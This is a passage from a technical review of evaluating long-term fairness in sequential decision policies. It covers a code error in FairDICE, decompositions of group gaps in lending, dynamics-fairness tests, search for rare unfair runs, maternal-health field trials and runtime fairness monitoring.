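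The benchmark scores did not show a problem. Kim and colleagues tested FairDICE on D4MORL, a set of simulated robot tasks with goals such as speed and low energy use. FairDICE matched or beat three methods that each take a list of preferences between the goals as an input. Kim and colleagues left out versions of these methods without this input because they generally did worse. The comparison therefore did not include plain imitation with FairDICE's own network and training settings, which would have scored the same as FairDICE.

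Adema and colleagues suggest that imitation did so well because the agents that produced the data probably behaved alike even when their preferences differed somewhat, so imitating all of them gave a reasonable balance. Some datasets also consisted of a good agent's actions with random noise added. At test time, FairDICE used the average of the actions it had learned, which removed much of the noise and let it outperform the data it learned from.

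The error also made FairDICE look robust to the choice of β. Kim and colleagues reported strong results over a wide range of β, but when Adema and colleagues tested the released code, β made no statistically significant difference on any of the 12 datasets. Kim and colleagues had also omitted a term of the training formula from their paper because they hadn't noticed it making a meaningful difference. The term could not have made a difference because the part of the algorithm it changed had no influence on the policy.

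### What held after the correction

After Adema and colleagues fixed the error, FairDICE's results depended heavily on β. Most values made it worse than plain imitation. A value of about 0.1 often worked, but they found no clear rule for choosing β across datasets. With the best β for each dataset, FairDICE clearly beat imitation on the expert data for one simulated robot and did about as well as imitation on most of the others.

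The error did not affect the simpler tasks with discrete actions, including the four-room example described earlier. Adema and colleagues first tried to reproduce those results from the published description and reached 0.86 on Jain's index, compared with the original 0.996. They reproduced the results exactly only after Kim and colleagues sent them the code.

FairDICE produced less fair policies when it learned from biased data. When 80 percent of the recorded visits in the four-room task went to one goal, Jain's index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, against about 0.9 with balanced data. In another simulation, a government divided money among five groups with 100 members, and groups that had received more tended to get better options later. FairDICE came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions, but not when it learned from decisions that favoured one group. This is a serious limitation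 for lending, where past records may come from a biased lender.

### Baselines, components and tuning

An imitation baseline with the same network, data and training settings as FairDICE would have exposed the error. Researchers can also switch off one component at a time. Replacing all the importance weights with 1 would have left the scores unchanged, showing that the weights had no effect.

Testing on a small problem with a known answer takes even less work. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one action gives two objectives rewards of 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3 and 1. Nash welfare is highest when the policy chooses the first action 58 percent of the time. If the data contain that action 70 percent of the time, the policy should move from 70 towards 58 percent as β falls. Under the faulty formula, it would stay at 70. But researchers need to run this check with the same code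 as their main experiments, because FairDICE's discrete code would have passed even though the continuous code was wrong.

Tuning can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tries seven equally good values of β and reports the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 1.35 standard deviations too high by luck alone. Adema and colleagues avoided this by choosing β with five random seeds and reporting results from five others. However, they chose it by running each policy in the simulator, which a bank with only old records can't do. Researchers should therefore report how many settings they tried, what data they used to choose among them, and whether they tuned the competing methods as carefully.

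### Would the gap exist under another policy?

Even if the code is correct, the policy may not be responsible for the gap that an evaluator measures. Lear and Zhang split the gap in qualification gains into three parts by comparing the policy with one that refuses everyone:

- The *Direct Policy Effect* comes from what decisions do to people's qualifications immediately.
- The *Indirect Policy Effect* is delayed. It arises because earlier decisions put people in situations where their qualifications change differently, whatever the bank decides next.
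- The *Spurious Policy Effect* is the gap that would arise if the bank refused everyone.

A hypothetical hybrid case separates the direct and delayed parts. In it, people move between situations as they would under the real policy, but at each step they gain only what they would have gained after a refusal.

Suppose everyone in A starts in good financial standing and everyone in B in poor standing. Without a loan, people in good standing gain 10 credit-score points a year and people in poor standing gain none. A loan adds 20 points in the year the bank makes it and puts the borrower in good standing from the next year on. For two years, the bank approves everyone in A and a random half of B.

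| | Gain in A | Gain in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hybrid case | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Real policy | 60 | 25 | 35 |

The spurious part is 20 points. The delayed part is 15 − 20 = −5 points, because loans in the first year put half of B in good standing. The direct part is 35 − 15 = 20 points. So the policy adds 15 points to the gap, and the other 20 would have arisen without any lending.

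The bank can't use these 20 points as an excuse, because it could reduce the gap by lending more to B. The figure also depends on which policy the evaluator compares against. If the bank approved everyone, A would gain 60 points and B would gain 50. With that policy as the comparison, only 10 points of the gap would count as independent of the bank's choices. Evaluators should therefore name the comparison policy and explain why they chose it.

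Lear and Zhang's printed formulas for the direct and delayed parts also contain a slip, using A's hybrid value where B's seems to be meant. In this example, they would give 35 and −20 instead of 20 and −5. The errors cancel when the three parts are added, so checking the total would not reveal them.

In Lear and Zhang's lending simulations, training reduced the direct part more than the delayed part. They link the direct part to *benefit fairness*, which requires people who would benefit equally from a loan to have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In the example, a loan immediately adds 20 points for anyone, so the bank violates benefit fairness by approving all of A and half of B. Approving everyone would remove the direct part. Benefit fairness doesn't always remove it, because members of one group may more often be in situations where a loan helps.

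### Does the environment treat the groups differently?

In the example above, someone from B in good standing would gain as much as someone from A. The groups' gains differ under the refuse-everyone policy only because they start in different positions. In *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, Deng and colleagues describe such an environment as having *dynamics fairness*, which means that group membership has no direct effect on a person's reward or next state. InsightFair, their planner described earlier, tests for this by comparing the groups after the same action in the same state:

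$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid A,s,a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid B,s,a]\big)\Pr(s,a\mid B)$$

Here *R* is the reward, and a second version of the formula uses the next state instead. Suppose *R* is the number of credit-score points a borrower gains, and 70 percent of B's records are loans to people with low scores. After such a loan, borrowers in A gain 30 points and borrowers in B gain 20. In the other 30 percent, both groups gain the same amount. The result is 0.7 × (30 − 20) = 7 points, so the environment favours A.

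If the result is not zero, equal treatment won't generally produce equal long-term outcomes. If the environment is fair and the groups start in the same position, any gap in their outcomes comes from the decisions.

Deng and colleagues tried the test in an inspection setting adapted from ML-fairness-gym. They ran two sweeps, which they describe as 64 experiments in total, varying how much the reward or the dynamics favoured one group. The estimates were close to zero when neither group had an advantage and grew with the advantage.

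A result of zero doesn't prove that the environment is fair. If A gained 10 points more than B in half the cases and 10 fewer in the other half, the differences would cancel. The test also assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant. If families in A can help with repayments and the records don't include family wealth, the effect of wealth will look like an effect of group membership.

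### Searching for rare unfair runs

A policy can have a high average fairness score even if some runs are very unfair. If 990 of 1,000 runs score 0.98 on Jain's index and the other 10 score 0.5, the average is still 0.975. Random test runs may also miss these failures. If 1 percent of runs are unfair, an evaluator who tries 100 runs has a 37 percent chance of seeing no unfair ones.

In *FairTest*, Wang and Xie (2026) deliberately search for unfair runs in teams of agents, such as service robots, where one robot may stay idle while the others do all the work. A run counts as a failure if Jain's index for the agents' rewards is at or below a threshold. The threshold was 0.80 in two of their three tasks and 0.67 in the third, which is the score when two of three agents share the reward equally and the other gets nothing.

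FairTest uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters promising runs and keeps the best ones. It alters a run by returning to a recorded moment, slightly changing the agents' positions and speeds, and letting the policy continue from there. It also splices runs together at points where the team was in a similar situation. To choose which runs to pursue, it predicts how fair each one will be and measures how uncertain the policy was about its actions, because a small change may switch an uncertain action to a different one and lead to an unfair result.

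Wang and Xie allowed each method 18,000 runs and tested policies trained with two algorithms, IQL and QMIX. The table shows the average number of failures found. GMT is an existing method that generates unusual starting states.

| Task and algorithm | Random testing | GMT | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, IQL | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Navigation, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
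| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
| Pursuit, IQL | 883 | 499 | 4,523 |
| Pursuit, QMIX | 433 | 273 | 1,931 |

FairTest found the most failures in every case, but the comparison may not be entirely even. Its failure counts for foraging exceed the stated budget of 18,000 runs. Each of its three rounds also begins with 7,500 random runs, and these 22,500 runs alone exceed the budget. If the budget excludes some of these runs, FairTest had more chances to find failures than the other methods.

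Wang and Xie also tested the components of their method separately. In the pursuit task with IQL, an unguided search found 908 failures. Guiding the search with the fairness and uncertainty scores raised this to 1,046. Also using the scores to filter the candidates raised it to 4,523, so most of the improvement came from the filter.

An evaluation should report both the failure rate in ordinary runs and the worst cases a search can find. The number of failures a search finds doesn't measure how often the policy fails in practice, because the search is designed to find failures and may create situations that would rarely occur. In the navigation task with IQL, about 1 in 210 random runs failed.

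FairTest measures fairness between agents, not between demographic groups. To adapt it for lending, one could replace each agent's reward with a group's return or approval rate, then search for failures across different starting populations and random repayment outcomes. The most useful failures to find would be those that could plausibly happen to a real bank.

### Horizons, seeds and assumptions

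How an evaluation ranks two policies can depend on when it stops. Suppose researchers train two lending policies 20 times each, using different random seeds. The groups start with a 20-percentage-point gap in qualification rates. The table gives invented results for this gap.

| Gap in percentage points | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10, average | 6 | 12 |
| Step 100, average | 14 | 4 |
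| Step 100, range across training runs | 12 to 17 | 1 to 31 |
| Step 100, average if the starting gap is 40 | 15 | 18 |
| Step 100, average if denial also lowers scores | 16 | 22 |

An evaluation that stopped at step 10 would favour X, but one that measured only step 100 would favour Y. Y's average also hides a training run in which the gap grew to 31 points. If the groups start further apart, or if being denied a loan does harm, X has the smaller gap at step 100.

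Researchers should publish the whole curve and choose which steps to compare before they see the results. They should also say what a step represents. In Lear and Zhang's simulation, one person applies for a loan at each step, so 100 steps might be a single day at a large bank. In a model where a step is a yearly round of lending, 100 steps would be a century. If the gap is still changing at the last step, the evaluation doesn't show where it will settle.

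Testing one trained policy many times, as in the SELLF results, doesn't show how much retraining would change the outcome. If one training run in ten goes badly wrong, there is a 59 percent chance that five runs will all look fine, and a 12 percent chance that 20 will. Lear and Zhang averaged over several training runs because their results varied so much, but readers would learn more about failures from the range or the individual results than from an average.

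The starting population and the rule for how people respond to decisions need the same treatment. A useful set of tests includes groups that start out equal, groups that start further apart than in the training data, and at least one response rule under which loans harm some borrowers. The FairSense tool described earlier can automate a larger sweep. For each case, the evaluation should report each group's results as well as the gap. If a measure depends on whether denied applicants would have repaid, the evaluation should also report where those outcomes came from.

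### Evidence from field trials

Some of the largest field trials of sequential allocation come from a maternal health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit. The programme sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90 percent of whom live below the international poverty line. Many stop listening, so health workers phone some of them each week to encourage them to continue. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that chooses whom to call. ARMMAN has used it since April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers.

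SAHELI uses a *restless bandit*, in which the arms can change even when the learner doesn't choose them. Each woman is an arm, and she counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The system estimates how a call would change each woman's future listening, then gives priority to the women a call would help most.

| Trial | Women | What the researchers compared | Result |
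|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23,003 | SAHELI's choices, calls in rotation, no calls | Loss of engagement 32% lower with SAHELI than with no calls |
| Second | 9,000 | Two ways of training the system, no calls | Loss of engagement 31% and 10% lower than with no calls |
| Third | 34,453 | Calls chosen by the system, no calls | 28% improvement on a question about taking calcium after delivery |

In the first trial, calling women in rotation reduced the loss of engagement by only 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. So the benefit came from choosing the right women to call, not just from making calls. In the second trial, the more effective version learned to make good choices directly, while the other learned to predict women's behaviour accurately and then chose based on those predictions.

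The third trial, described in more detail in *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), tested whether calls also changed health behaviour. Answers about taking iron pills improved by 22 percent, but the evidence for this effect (p = 0.098) was weaker than for the calcium result (p = 0.041). The survey had 23 questions, so about one would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 even if the calls had no effect. The comparison was also less reliable than one based on the original random assignment, because it included only women in the treatment group who had answered the health worker's call. The researchers matched them with similar women in the control group.

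These trials give good evidence that sequential allocation can help people, but they did not test long-term group fairness. None compared a policy trained to be fair between groups with one that was not, and none followed a gap between groups over several years. In the first two trials, the researchers measured engagement for six or seven weeks of calls. In the third, each woman could receive at most one call. Making the trial arms similar in education or income helps make the comparison between policies fair, but doesn't show whether poorer women benefited as much as others.

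*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) says that ARMMAN doesn't collect data on caste or religion, so the researchers used indicators such as education and income for fairness testing. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) reports a what-if analysis of 2,127 women in the same programme. Each woman had a risk score from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. The goal was to move calls from women with scores of 0 and 1 to those with scores of 2 and 3. But calls and listening also fell among women with a score of 2. Reporting only the total for women with scores of 2 and 3 could have hidden this drop.

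A trial of long-term fairness would need to be large. Detecting a difference in a policy's effect between two equal-sized groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The first SAHELI trial had 23,003 women, and its main result was only just significant (p = 0.044). A lending trial might also have to randomise whole towns or branches instead of individuals, because a policy can change who applies and how people around the borrowers behave.

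### Monitoring a policy in use

A policy that passes its tests can still become unfair later, because of outside events or the effects of its own decisions. Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, developed monitors that continually update an estimate of a running system's bias. Unlike a simulation, such a monitor uses real measurements and needs very few assumptions about how people respond. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) applies a similar approach to systems whose inner workings are unknown. It checks whether the current run is fair, whereas proving that all possible runs are fair requires some knowledge of how the system works.

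Suppose a bank wants the gap in approval rates between groups A and B to stay below 5 percentage points. After 200 applications from each group, it has approved 60 percent in A and 50 percent in B. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 20 points, so the bank can't yet tell whether it has broken its limit. If the rates are the same after 2,000 applications from each group, the interval is about 7 to 13 points, and the bank has good evidence that the gap is too large.

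Frequent checks increase the risk of false alarms. A bank that tests each month's new data at the 5 percent level would expect about six false alarms in ten years, even if it was always fair. The monitor's confidence intervals must therefore allow for repeated checks. The bank also has to decide how much old data to include. Ten years of data give a precise average but can hide a recent change, while one month of data may be too noisy to show anything.

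*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitoring from *enforcement*, in which the system intervenes to keep fairness within a target range. For example, an enforcer could change some of the bank's decisions when the gap in approval rates approaches 5 points. This prevents some violations, but an applicant's result can then depend on who applied shortly before. A monitor avoids this problem but is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on its warnings. Before deployment, the bank should decide who that is and under what conditions it would suspend the policy.

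Monitoring can show approval rates immediately, but it may take years to show whether loans improved borrowers' finances. It also can't show what would have happened under another policy. If the gap in credit scores grows during a recession, the bank's lending may have widened it or kept it from growing even more. The bank could find out by keeping the old policy in some randomly chosen branches and comparing the gap there with the gap elsewhere.
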